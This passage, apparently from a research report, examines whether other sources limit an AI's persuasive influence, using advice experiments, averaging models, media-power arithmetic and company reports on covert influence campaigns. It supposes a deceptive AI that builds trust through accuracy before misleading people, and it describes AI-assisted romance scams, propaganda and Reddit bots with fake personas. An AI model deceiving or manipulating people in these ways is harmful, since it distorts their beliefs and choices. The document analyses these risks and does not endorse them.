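| Moral adviser | Yes | 75 | 18 |
| Moral adviser | No | 78 | 19 |

The direction of the advice changed the majority verdict in every row. Neither the named source nor the argument made a statistically detectable difference. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot evidently did not protect people much.

These gaps look larger than most in this field, partly because of how the experiment worked. Each gap compares people who received opposite recommendations, so a single recommendation moved people less than the full gap. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how much less. As planned, Krügel and colleagues also counted only the 1,269 people who could later identify their adviser and what it had recommended, which removed those who had paid little attention. Participants faced no consequences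 for their judgement and didn't have to push anyone.

Krügel and colleagues think that people in a painful dilemma welcome any recommendation as a way out, and find reasons for their choice afterwards. This would explain why the argument added nothing. *Tailored to you* describes a more recent experiment, by Landes and colleagues, which suggests that arguments do matter, since people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when it came with a bad justification. The two results are compatible if a bad argument gives people something to object to while a bare recommendation does not.

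Each result is harder to reconcile with the finding that an AI persuades people better when it makes more factual claims. But people in the political experiments had given an opinion beforehand, whereas Krügel and colleagues' participants had not. People who already hold a view may need reasons to give it up, while those without one may accept a recommendation without reasons. The pension experiment fits this only partly, because its participants had made a first choice and the explanation still had no clear effect.

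An AI can also influence people who have not asked for its opinion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences, which the researchers had made favour one side. On a five-point scale, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had not.

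The scale runs from 1 to 5, so this shift is a little over a tenth of its length. Relative to the scale, it is roughly as large as the 13-point effect of an AI that openly argued its case, although the questions and participants differed too much for an exact comparison. The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of participants who had AI help described its suggestions as reasonable and balanced, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the effect.

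The information scientist Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, worries that such a shift could decide a close election. The experiments did not measure votes, but they give reason to doubt that people can guard against an AI's influence by discounting its advice, because many participants did not realise there was anything to discount.

### When the adviser is wrong

It is sensible to follow an adviser who is usually right. The danger is that people may follow wrong advice as readily as right advice, and several experiments in 2026 tested whether they can tell the difference.

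In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's recommendations were right 75 per cent of the time. People followed about 72 per cent of the correct recommendations and 61 per cent of the incorrect ones, so they were only slightly able to tell them apart. They made the right decision about 64 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by always following the AI. But following it more often would also have left them more exposed if the AI had been less accurate or had tried to deceive them. Richer displays of the AI's advice did not help people tell good recommendations from bad ones.

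An older idea about human advice is that people protect themselves by sticking to what they already think. This protection should be weakest when they know very little. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) examined that case in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using five experiments with 3,132 participants in all. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. Few people write about such details online, and the AI model in the experiments got almost every question wrong.

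In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult the AI. A later experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. Without AI, participants answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly and rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100. With AI, they answered 10 per cent correctly and rated their confidence at about 76.

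Paying for accuracy helped a little. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI slightly less often and answered 17 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 33 per cent for people with the same payments but no AI. In the final experiment, the advice appeared unrequested, as AI summaries now do in many search engines. Among people who were not paid for accuracy, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35 per cent to 1 per cent.

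Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions because the AI would fail on them, so the results don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. Three newer models they checked were often right on all but the hardest question. Participants also had some reason to trust a technology that usually answers factual questions well. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it.

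Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school found similar behaviour on reasoning problems that tempt people into a wrong first answer. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answers without reasoning for oneself. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. Published accounts differ on how often people accepted the wrong answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* gives 80 per cent, while The Evidence-Based Investor gives 73.2 per cent. The latter also reports that access to the AI raised confidence by 11.7 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

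In all of these experiments, the adviser was new to the participants. People who use a chatbot for months might learn when to distrust it. Studies of human advice give some support for this, since they find that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that an adviser who makes mistakes can easily lose a good reputation. Jones and colleagues tested whether the same happens with AI by varying how often an AI adviser was right over five conversations.

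When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adjusted well. They came to trust the AI 67 per cent of the time if it had always been right, and only 21 per cent of the time if it had always been wrong. When they did not learn the answers, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the one that was always right. Jones and colleagues treat the two AIs as equally persuasive in that case. Talking with the AI for up to five minutes per question did not help people recognise that it was misleading them.

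The results also bear on whether an AI could patiently earn someone's trust and then abuse it. Trust in the AI was high from the beginning and fell when people saw it make mistakes. For the most part, it did not build up over the conversations. But a good record helped the AI more than it helped human advisers, so a deceptive AI would gain something by being accurate until the moment that mattered. In one conversation that Jones and colleagues reproduce, an AI that had been right four times in a row talked a participant out of a correct answer on the fifth question.

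Five short conversations are poor evidence of what years of use would do, and the participants in the first experiment were students answering questions they had no personal stake in. The questions were also difficult, so it was reasonable for participants to welcome help. In a preliminary test, other students had chosen the right answer from two options only 47 per cent of the time. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted persuasion best.

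Whether people can correct their trust in an AI depends on whether, and how soon, they find out that it was wrong. A person who gets the wrong train time from a chatbot will know by the end of the day. Someone who gets bad pension advice may not find out for decades, and someone who votes based on a false claim may never learn that it was false unless another source tells them.

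## Whether other sources limit the influence of one

A voter who gets a false claim from a chatbot may hear the truth from a newspaper, a friend or a rival candidate. The other-sources argument holds only if this happens often enough to keep any one source's influence small. The persuasion experiments did not test this, because nobody argued the other side. A small mathematical model helps identify what the other sources must be like for the argument to hold.

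### A model of repeated averaging

In 1974 Morris DeGroot described a group of people whose opinions are each represented by a number. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) uses this model to work out when a large group will arrive at the truth.

Suppose opinions about a false claim range from 0 (complete disbelief) to 1 (complete belief), and everybody starts at 0. An AI that everybody consults always states that the claim is true, so its position stays at 1. Each person gives the AI a weight of only 0.05 and spreads the remaining 0.95 over people's current opinions, including their own.

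After one round everybody's belief is 0.05. In the second round it is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0975, because the other people have now heard the AI too. After *t* rounds the belief is

1 − 0.95^*t*

which reaches about a half after 14 rounds and nine-tenths after 45, and goes on rising toward 1. Everybody ends up agreeing with a source that never had more than a twentieth of their attention. The other people supply 95 per cent of what each person hears, but they do not hold anyone back for long, since they are passing on a growing share of the AI's message.

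Belief rises less if a newspaper also reports in every round that the claim is false. In this example, people give the newspaper a weight of 0.15, the AI 0.05, and each other 0.80. Belief stops rising when the AI raises it as much as the newspaper lowers it in each round. If *a* is the AI's weight and *b* is the newspaper's, that level is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), which here is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25. The weight that people give each other affects how quickly belief reaches this level but doesn't change the level.

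The newspaper limits the AI's influence on readers much less if its reporters take material from the AI. If half of the newspaper's content repeats the AI's claim, its average position is 0.5 instead of 0, and readers' belief settles at (0.05 + 0.15 × 0.5) ÷ 0.20, or 0.625.

| What people hear besides each other | Belief after 1 round | After 14 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0.05 | 0.51 | 1 |
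| AI and an independent newspaper | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| AI and a newspaper that half copies it | 0.125 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| AI and a newspaper that copies it fully | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1 |

The newspaper that half copies the AI eventually limits people's belief in the claim, but until then it spreads the claim faster than the AI could alone. People would therefore be better off with no newspaper for the first 14 rounds and some time after.

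The newspaper also has to keep publishing rebuttals. If it prints only one, in the fifteenth round, belief in that round is 0.46 instead of 0.54. This returns belief to its level from three rounds earlier, after which it starts rising again. Even an independent newspaper that keeps publishing rebuttals makes no difference in the first round, because there is no belief yet to reduce. Other sources are therefore a better defence against slow propaganda than against a fraud that succeeds in an afternoon.

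Under this model, other sources limit an AI's influence if they are independent of it and keep contradicting it, but having many of them is not enough.

*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) models people who meet at random and some sources, such as political parties or media outlets, whose views never change. When these sources disagree, the people who hear them never settle on a common view, and their opinions keep changing.

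In the simplest case, a person hears equally often from two opposed sources, one with an opinion of 0 and the other with an opinion of 1. Each time, she moves her opinion a fraction *θ* of the way toward that of the source she has just heard. Her opinion averages 0.5 over the long run for any *θ*, but its variance is *θ* ÷ (4(2 − *θ*)), so it swings more the more she trusts each source. If she moves 30 per cent of the way each time, a typical weight of advice, her opinion averages 0.65 just after she hears from the source at 1 and 0.35 just after she hears from the source at 0.

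An opposing source can therefore keep someone's average opinion over time in the middle without controlling what they think on the day they vote or sign a contract. The last source a person hears from has an advantage, and people can consult a chatbot at the moment they decide, when a newspaper or friend may not be available.

Acemoglu and colleagues also analyze a chain of two people with opposed sources at each end, one at 0 and the other at 1. Each person hears only the other person and the source beside them. Over time, the opinion of the person next to the source at 0 averages one-third, although they never hear the source at 1 directly. In the same way, friends who use AI could influence people who refuse to use it.

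Golub and Jackson's main result is that if everyone starts with an independent error, the errors in a large group can cancel out and leave an accurate consensus. This happens only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks toward zero as the group grows. The errors don't cancel out if a small set of sources gets a lasting share of everyone's attention, even indirectly. A chatbot with a billion users could be such a source. Its errors could survive in what its users all come to believe, even if it shifted each user's views only slightly and didn't try to deceive anyone.

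The model is crude in ways that could favour either side. Golub and Jackson point out that its weights never change and that the people in it don't allow for hearing the same information several times. Real people can give less weight to a source that misleads them, though in the experiments by Jones and colleagues they did so only if they learned the right answers. A typical chatbot also doesn't take the same position with every user. The one that Maier and colleagues tested mostly agreed with its users, and a source that agrees with people does not move them all in one direction.

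People also tend to drift back to their earlier views, as most did in the months after talking with a persuasive AI. If everyone gave their starting opinion a weight of 0.05 in each round, belief with no newspaper would stop at 0.5 instead of approaching 1. The weights are invented and a round could be a day or a year, so the model cannot predict how far a real AI would move anyone.

### Several advisers at once

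Psychologists have studied how people combine several opinions, although the advisers were human and the questions were factual. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked students to date 24 events from the past 300 years. Each student then saw two, four or eight estimates, drawn at random from earlier students' answers, and could revise their own. Students earned 25 cents for each final estimate that was more accurate than average.

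Advice from two advisers reduced the students' average error from about 70 years to 52, or by 27 per cent. Four advisers reduced it by 28 per cent and eight by 33 per cent, so most of the improvement came with the first two. But the students kept their first estimate unchanged about four times in ten, as often with eight advisers as with two, although fewer than one in twenty of all their first estimates had been correct.

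Yaniv and Milyavsky then looked for a simple rule that would reproduce the students' final estimates. With four or eight advisers, the rule that fit best was to discard the one or two opinions furthest from one's own and average the rest, which they call egocentric trimming. A student who guessed 1850 and saw 1840, 1860, 1870 and 1940 would tend to ignore 1940 and settle near 1855. The students would have been more accurate if they had instead discarded the opinions furthest from those of the whole group.

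In a second experiment, 75 people each saw two computer-generated opinions, one three times as far from the person's own estimate as the other. Participants gave their own first estimate an average weight of 0.71, compared with the one third it would have had if they had treated all three opinions equally. The other two opinions therefore had a combined weight of about 0.29, roughly what a single opinion usually has on its own. People who knew less about the subject gave their own estimate a weight of 0.60, and those who knew more gave it 0.83.

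Comparisons between separate experiments are loose, but advisers seem to compete for a limited amount of influence, so a second adviser takes some away from the first. This is good evidence that other sources limit the influence of one. Trimming also helps, at least against an AI that makes outlandish claims while everyone else says something sensible.

Trimming can also preserve an AI's influence. Once an AI has changed someone's mind, the doctor's and the newspaper's opinions are the furthest from that person's own, so those are the ones trimming discards. An AI might also keep its opinion from being discarded by staying close to what the person thinks and changing their view in small steps. Yaniv and Milyavsky let people revise each estimate only once, so their experiments do not test this.

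The advisers in these experiments gave only numbers, which are easier to dismiss than reasons. An AI that argues for a position can persuade people who start out opposed to it, at least when nobody argues the other side.

The sources must also be independent, and people are bad at judging whether they are. In a 2011 comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, Yaniv wrote that people undervalue independent opinions when they conflict and overvalue agreement among opinions from related sources. Golub and Jackson cite similar findings by Choi, Gale and Kariv, whose subjects reasoned fairly well in some three-person networks but had trouble with repeated observations and with second-hand information of uncertain origin.

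Someone might ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, read the AI summary at the top of a search page, and then ask a friend who looked it up on the same chatbot. The three answers agree, so the person will probably feel surer than if they had asked a pharmacist who hesitated. In the averaging model, copying does harm by removing a contradiction. Yaniv's comment suggests a further harm, which is that people may give sources extra weight because they agree.

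### What people consult

AI is still a minor source of news and political information, and most people who use it also use other sources. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the British general election of July 2024 for *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They asked where the voters had found political information during the previous four weeks. Television came first at 54 per cent, followed by social media (36), websites (33), internet search (29), radio (28) and newspapers (27). Chatbots came last at 9 per cent. These figures add up to 216 per cent, so the average voter named about two of the seven sources.

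The survey also produced a higher figure from a different question. When the researchers asked chatbot users what they had used chatbots for, 32 per cent mentioned current affairs or political issues, equivalent to 13 per cent of all eligible voters. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the AI Security Institute's own summary of the research, gives this as "one in eight". Some people may ask a chatbot about politics without thinking of it as one of their sources.

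The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's annual survey of news audiences provides more recent figures. Across 48 markets, 54 per cent of respondents got news from social media and video networks, 52 per cent from television and 51 per cent from news organisations' websites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and that only 1 per cent called AI their main source. Press Gazette reports that chatbot use for news was not rising in Britain or the United States.

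The Online Citizen reports that 56 per cent of people used social media, video networks or chatbots for news. That is only two points more than the share using social media or video networks, so about four in five of those who got news from a chatbot must also have got it from one of these other sources. The heaviest users of news were also the most likely to use chatbots for it, at 18 per cent, compared with 7 per cent of people who looked at the news once a day. For news, at least for now, it is fairly safe to assume that people who hear from an AI also hear from others.

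Other sources are less likely to limit a chatbot's influence on private questions. In the British survey, 18 per cent of chatbot users had asked about personal matters such as health or relationships, and 11 per cent had sought legal or financial advice. Television won't contradict what a chatbot says about a user's marriage, and a friend might do so only if the user mentions it.

Even in news, some people use a chatbot to judge other sources. The Reuters Institute found that a third of those who used chatbots for news had asked one whether a news source was reliable. This use ranked high in places with little press freedom or low trust in news, including Turkey, Hong Kong, Hungary and Romania. A good answer could protect people from propaganda, but an AI that advises people on whom to trust can change how much weight they give its competitors as well as itself. In the averaging model, if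 the AI persuaded people to cut the independent newspaper's weight from 0.15 to 0.05, belief in the false claim would settle at 0.5 instead of 0.25.

### From attention to votes

A small audience can still matter in an election. Prat (2018), in *Media Power*, defines a media organisation's power as its ability to get voters to make choices they would not make if reporting were unbiased. If a voter follows four news sources, each has a quarter of that voter's attention. A source's attention share is its average share across all voters, including those who never use it. Prat shows in a 2015 draft that, in the simplest case, power is proportional to *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), where *a* is the attention share.

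A simple example leads to the same formula. Suppose each voter remembers one story, from one of their sources chosen at random, and votes accordingly. A source with a 10 per cent share of attention always favours one candidate, who therefore gets that 10 per cent of the vote. To tie, the candidate needs another 40 percentage points from the remaining 90, or 44.4 per cent of the remaining voters. A candidate who would have lost by 55.6 to 44.4 with honest reporting now ties, so the source has overturned a margin of about 11 points, which is 0.1 ÷ 0.9.

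Prat intended such figures as upper limits. He assumed that voters believe what they hear and do not abandon a source that becomes biased, and that its owner cares only about winning. On those assumptions, News Corp, which owned Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, could have overturned a 22-point margin in the United States in 2012. Prat also used earlier estimates of how much Fox News and newspapers had influenced votes. These implied that about 91 per cent of voters were immune and that the effects were roughly a tenth as large. Even then, News Corp had a 9 per cent chance of being able to swing a presidential election.

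The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of chatbots' influence. If 10 per cent of voters get news from chatbots and each also follows four other sources, chatbots have an attention share of 2 per cent. They could overturn a margin of about two points if every chatbot favoured the same candidate and every user believed it. Columbia Business School reports that Prat and Kennedy found at least one media organisation with a share of 8 per cent or more in each of 36 countries, so chatbots would rank well behind the leading broadcasters.

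However, if half of all voters used chatbots for news and followed only two other sources, the share would be nearly 17 per cent and the margin 20 points, close to the limit for News Corp. Other sources limit this kind of power only while people keep using them. The formula also combines an organisation's outlets, and one AI company's model may supply a chatbot, a search summary and a newspaper's writing tool. Counting these as three separate sources would understate the company's share.

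### A chatbot compared with a search engine

Besides their survey, Luettgau and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,147 people in Britain. Participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated all the statements again.

People became better informed about the topics they researched, whichever tool they used. On a seven-point scale, the gap between their belief in true statements and in false ones grew by about a quarter of a point more on those topics than on the others. The estimated difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible, but the interval extends beyond that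 range in both directions. The result is therefore compatible with no difference or with a modest advantage for either tool.

This is reassuring about ordinary chatbots as a replacement for search, but each participant used only one source, so it does not test whether one source corrects another. It may even be slight evidence against search as a safeguard, because if people reach much the same beliefs with either tool, a search will seldom contradict what a chatbot has told them. That matters when the chatbot is wrong, and a search then helps only if the chatbot did not pick up its mistake from the web.

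In a follow-up with 1,711 people, the researchers told some versions of GPT-4o to persuade users of a randomly chosen view and others to flatter users by supporting what they already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to how well people distinguished true statements from false ones. This may not contradict the experiments on political persuasion, because people here were looking up information rather than listening to an advocate. The AI also argued for different sides with different people, and the main comparison measured belief in true and false statements rather than movement toward the AI's side, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

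Participants with a chatbot finished their research in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for those with a search engine. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that this saving could encourage more people to switch to chatbots. According to the institute's summary of the work, a search engine lists different sources, whereas a chatbot gives a single fluent answer. A person who switches would see fewer disagreements between sources unless they went looking for them.

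### Whether people check

Many chatbots now link to the pages behind their answers, so users can check a claim in seconds. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines and 17 per cent for social media.

The figure for chatbots is low mainly because few people use them for news. In those markets 9 per cent did, so the 4 per cent is somewhat under half of those who use chatbots for news. These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how often they check. Still, doubt does lead some people to other sources. Those who clicked through from a chatbot were more likely than users of search or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about the source, and less likely to say they wanted more detail.

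Others take a link as proof enough. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with twenty people who used AI to find news. They looked through the citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without opening any, and some said they could trust the AI because they trusted the outlet it cited. Yet chatbots tested by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, misattributed quotations, invented links and sometimes cited copies of articles instead of the originals. Someone who reads only the names therefore trusts the AI's claim more because of the newspaper, without learning what the newspaper reported.

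Twenty interviews cannot establish how common this is. CJR also reports that the same people used chatbots to orient themselves on a subject but still went to established outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories. In a separate set of 53 interviews, people described chatbots as a supplement to journalism. If this is typical, people check other sources most when a mistake would hurt them most, which is when such checks matter most for limiting a chatbot's influence. In the experiment on personal advice, however, people reported following a chatbot's suggestions about as often when the stakes were higher.

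Low trust in chatbots gives the argument a little more support. Only 20 per cent of people told the Reuters Institute that they trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37 per cent who trusted most news most of the time. But the 20 per cent figure is an average that includes many people who never use a chatbot. Among users, 44 per cent trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users, so the people who doubt chatbots most are mostly those who don't use them.

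Even a person who checks a chatbot's answer may not reach an independent source. By March 2026 Google had introduced AI summaries in every market that the Reuters Institute surveyed except France. Google leaves them out of some news searches, especially about breaking stories, but shows them for broader questions related to the news. So someone who doubts a chatbot's account of the background to a war and searches Google may find another AI's account at the top of the page. Comparing AI systems from different companies can still expose random mistakes, but it is less likely to expose errors that both systems learned from the same articles.

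On some subjects, people have few other sources to consult. CJR describes research by Marianne Aubin Le Quéré on American counties with hardly any local journalism. When she searched for subjects such as a county's crime statistics, Google's AI summaries were shorter and less specific, and relied heavily on large databases and aggregators. The figures were not necessarily wrong, but a resident who doubted them would have no local reporter's account to compare them with.

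## Whether an AI online can find an audience

Participants in persuasion experiments are already listening. On the open internet, influence also depends on exposure, meaning how many people see a message and how often. The total shift in a population's opinion is roughly the number of people reached times the average effect on each. An AI that moves people by 13 points but reaches only 10 people has less total effect than a debater who moves people by 8 points and reaches 34.

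The median conversation in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted 14 minutes, so one person could hold about 34 of them in an eight-hour working day. A system running 10,000 conversations at once could hold about 343,000 in the same eight hours, as many as 10,000 human persuaders, but only if 343,000 people are willing to talk to it.

A popular chatbot already has a large audience. If a fault or a deliberate change slanted ChatGPT's answers to one in a thousand of its 1.2 billion weekly users, 1.2 million people a week would read slanted answers without anyone having to attract their attention. Chatbots also reach people who never open them, because users now bring them into political arguments on social media, as Hackenburg and colleagues note.

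An AI agent acting by itself would normally start with no audience, like any unknown account. This would be true even if it ran on the same model as a famous chatbot, because the developer controls the chatbot and access to its users.

### The cost of a conversation

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much it costs to expose voters to a message. They followed the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps: a voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it.

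Once people had received the message, a chatbot and a human advocate persuaded them equally well. In a December 2024 survey, some Americans talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

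The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on ordinary advertisements on Meta's platforms, which produced 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. They also tried advertisements that offered a $1 reward, and calculated the cost of using Prolific, a site where people take surveys for pay. They divided the cost of a conversation by 0.05, the lasting effect in the survey, to get the cost per persuaded person.

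| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

Computing cost only about five cents per conversation. Nearly all the money went to getting someone to talk, so making the AI cheaper to run would hardly change the total cost.

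Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading someone with video advertisements on YouTube costs $100, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. But this result depends on how they discounted the effects measured in the survey. People in the survey had to watch the video attentively, which YouTube viewers need not do, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. The researchers used the lowest figure for the video and applied no discount to the chatbot.

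If the advertisement kept the median 14 per cent of its survey effect, it would cost about $7 per persuaded person. It becomes cheaper than every chatbot method once it keeps a little over 2 per cent. It is reasonable to reduce the chatbot's survey effect by less, because someone who types replies is at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that participants from the survey site seemed easier to persuade, or more willing to engage, than people who came through Meta. Newer models are more persuasive, but a 50 per cent larger effect would lower the cost of the cheapest chatbot method only to about $32 per persuaded person. The evidence does not establish that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade voters. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who has come to support a policy, and may not vote differently.

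The chatbot was also harder to scale up. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the reward, 73 exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot, fewer than one in a hundred. At that rate, a system would have to show its advertisement to nearly 39 million people to get the 343,000 conversations it could hold in eight hours. Showing it to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. The survey site had only about 110,000 active American users, of whom the chatbot could persuade about 5,500.

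These figures matter less to a fraudster, who can make a lot of money from one person. At $3.68 a conversation, reaching 200 people costs $736, so the fraudster profits if one of them hands over $1,000. A campaign that spent the same amount to persuade one person would have wasted its money.

Criminals already buy attention this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that showed paid advertisements to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram, where human scammers and automated messages took over. OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but its evidence comes mainly from what the scammers typed.

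### Campaigns that few people read

The researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown, largely because misinformation was already plentiful and demand limits how much of it people consume. Simon and Altay later took a similar view of AI's role in the 2024 elections. Since then, AI companies have published details of many covert campaigns that used their models, most of which found few readers.

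Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that most of the influence content the company found drew little or no authentic engagement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns from China with the same result. The table gives some examples.

| Campaign | Output | Audience found | Source |
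|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | Memes, videos and posts on several platforms | At most 4 views for a video and 108 for a meme on Pixiv | OpenAI |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Comments, and Facebook pages posing as news outlets | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical post | OpenAI |
| Network of fake local news sites | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on about 70 sites | Little observable engagement | Anthropic |
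| Complaints about American data centres | Comments and images on X | Little or no observable engagement | OpenAI |

One Russian campaign was close to a natural experiment. A user connected with Rybar, a network with a large following on Telegram, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found that six different accounts had posted six of them. The most popular tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the size of the following probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

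The most popular tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views as the least popular, although the same model wrote both from the same prompt. By comparison, the AI's effect in the persuasion experiments was less than three times that of an ordinary online worker. Hackenburg and colleagues argue more generally that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness from one piece of digital content to another. Even if an AI wrote three times as persuasively as a person, it would still reach almost nobody from an account with 827 followers.

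This record is only partly reassuring. The companies can describe only the campaigns they caught, and careful operators are harder to catch. Anthropic also interrupted several campaigns, including the network of fake news sites, before they could build an audience, so some may have failed partly for that reason. Both companies sell the models, so they have an interest in showing that misuse does little harm.

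Engagement is also an imperfect measure of influence. In CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024), the researcher Renée DiResta says that the most common AI accounts on X are "reply guys", which only echo other people's posts. Enough of them can make a view look more popular than it is, even if nobody answers or shares their replies. A page with few readers might also influence people through a search engine or chatbot that draws on it. The operators of the fake news network designed their articles to raise the sites' search rankings, though Anthropic gives no evidence that this worked.

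View counts can also overstate an audience. Anthropic describes a commercial platform, aimed mainly at Malaysia, that ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Customers could choose how many artificial views a politician's post would receive, and one request was for a million. The platform's records showed millions of views for one official, but Anthropic could not verify them and found no sign that the campaign had reached genuine communities.

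### Borrowing an audience

The campaigns that reached people mostly did so through outlets that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help produce pro-Russian material that a local radio station broadcast every day. Staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to write articles, captions and scripts for outlets with established readers and viewers. Anthropic found that AI-written propaganda reached its largest real audience through state media of this kind.

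Ordinary newspapers can unintentionally supply an audience. In another campaign, probably Russian, a ChatGPT user wrote commentary about African politics, much of which appeared under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from a Norwegian university. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that he exists. One of the campaign's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three newer ones had almost none, so the news sites were by far its best way to reach readers.

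An operator can also find an audience by impersonating someone who already has one. Anthropic reports a case in which people cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. This partly answers Timothy Lee's remark that an AI starts off with no friends, because the contacts believed they were talking to a person they already trusted. An impostor can reach only a few people this way, but they may be exactly the people it is targeting.

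In all of these cases, humans chose the targets and arranged the distribution, so the cases are evidence about AI as a tool. An independent agent could try the same methods, since submitting an article or buying an advertisement takes only an internet connection and some money, but a state broadcaster is unlikely to give airtime to an agent it doesn't know.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich's undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView found an audience among strangers. The experiment used dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Willison (2025) in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. A delta is the symbol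 a post's author awards to a comment that changed their view. PC Gamer reported in the headline of *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* that AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than humans.

People post on the forum to invite argument, so even a new account with no followers can find an audience there with little difficulty. Few places online work like this. The experiment also made little use of an AI's capacity for volume, since 1,783 comments in four months is about 15 a day, which one industrious person could write.

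The persuasion result is weak evidence as well. The university told 404 Media that the findings would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*), so other researchers cannot examine the finished analysis. A delta shows that someone publicly credited a comment with changing their opinion, but not how much it changed or how long the change lasted. The ordinary users in the comparison group may not have been trying especially hard to persuade anyone.

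It is also unclear why the comments were persuasive. According to Willison, researchers reviewed them before posting, so the AI was not acting alone. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that a second bot searched people's profiles to help tailor the replies. The accounts' false identities, which included a domestic violence counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, may also have helped. A human who lied in the same way might have been just as persuasive.

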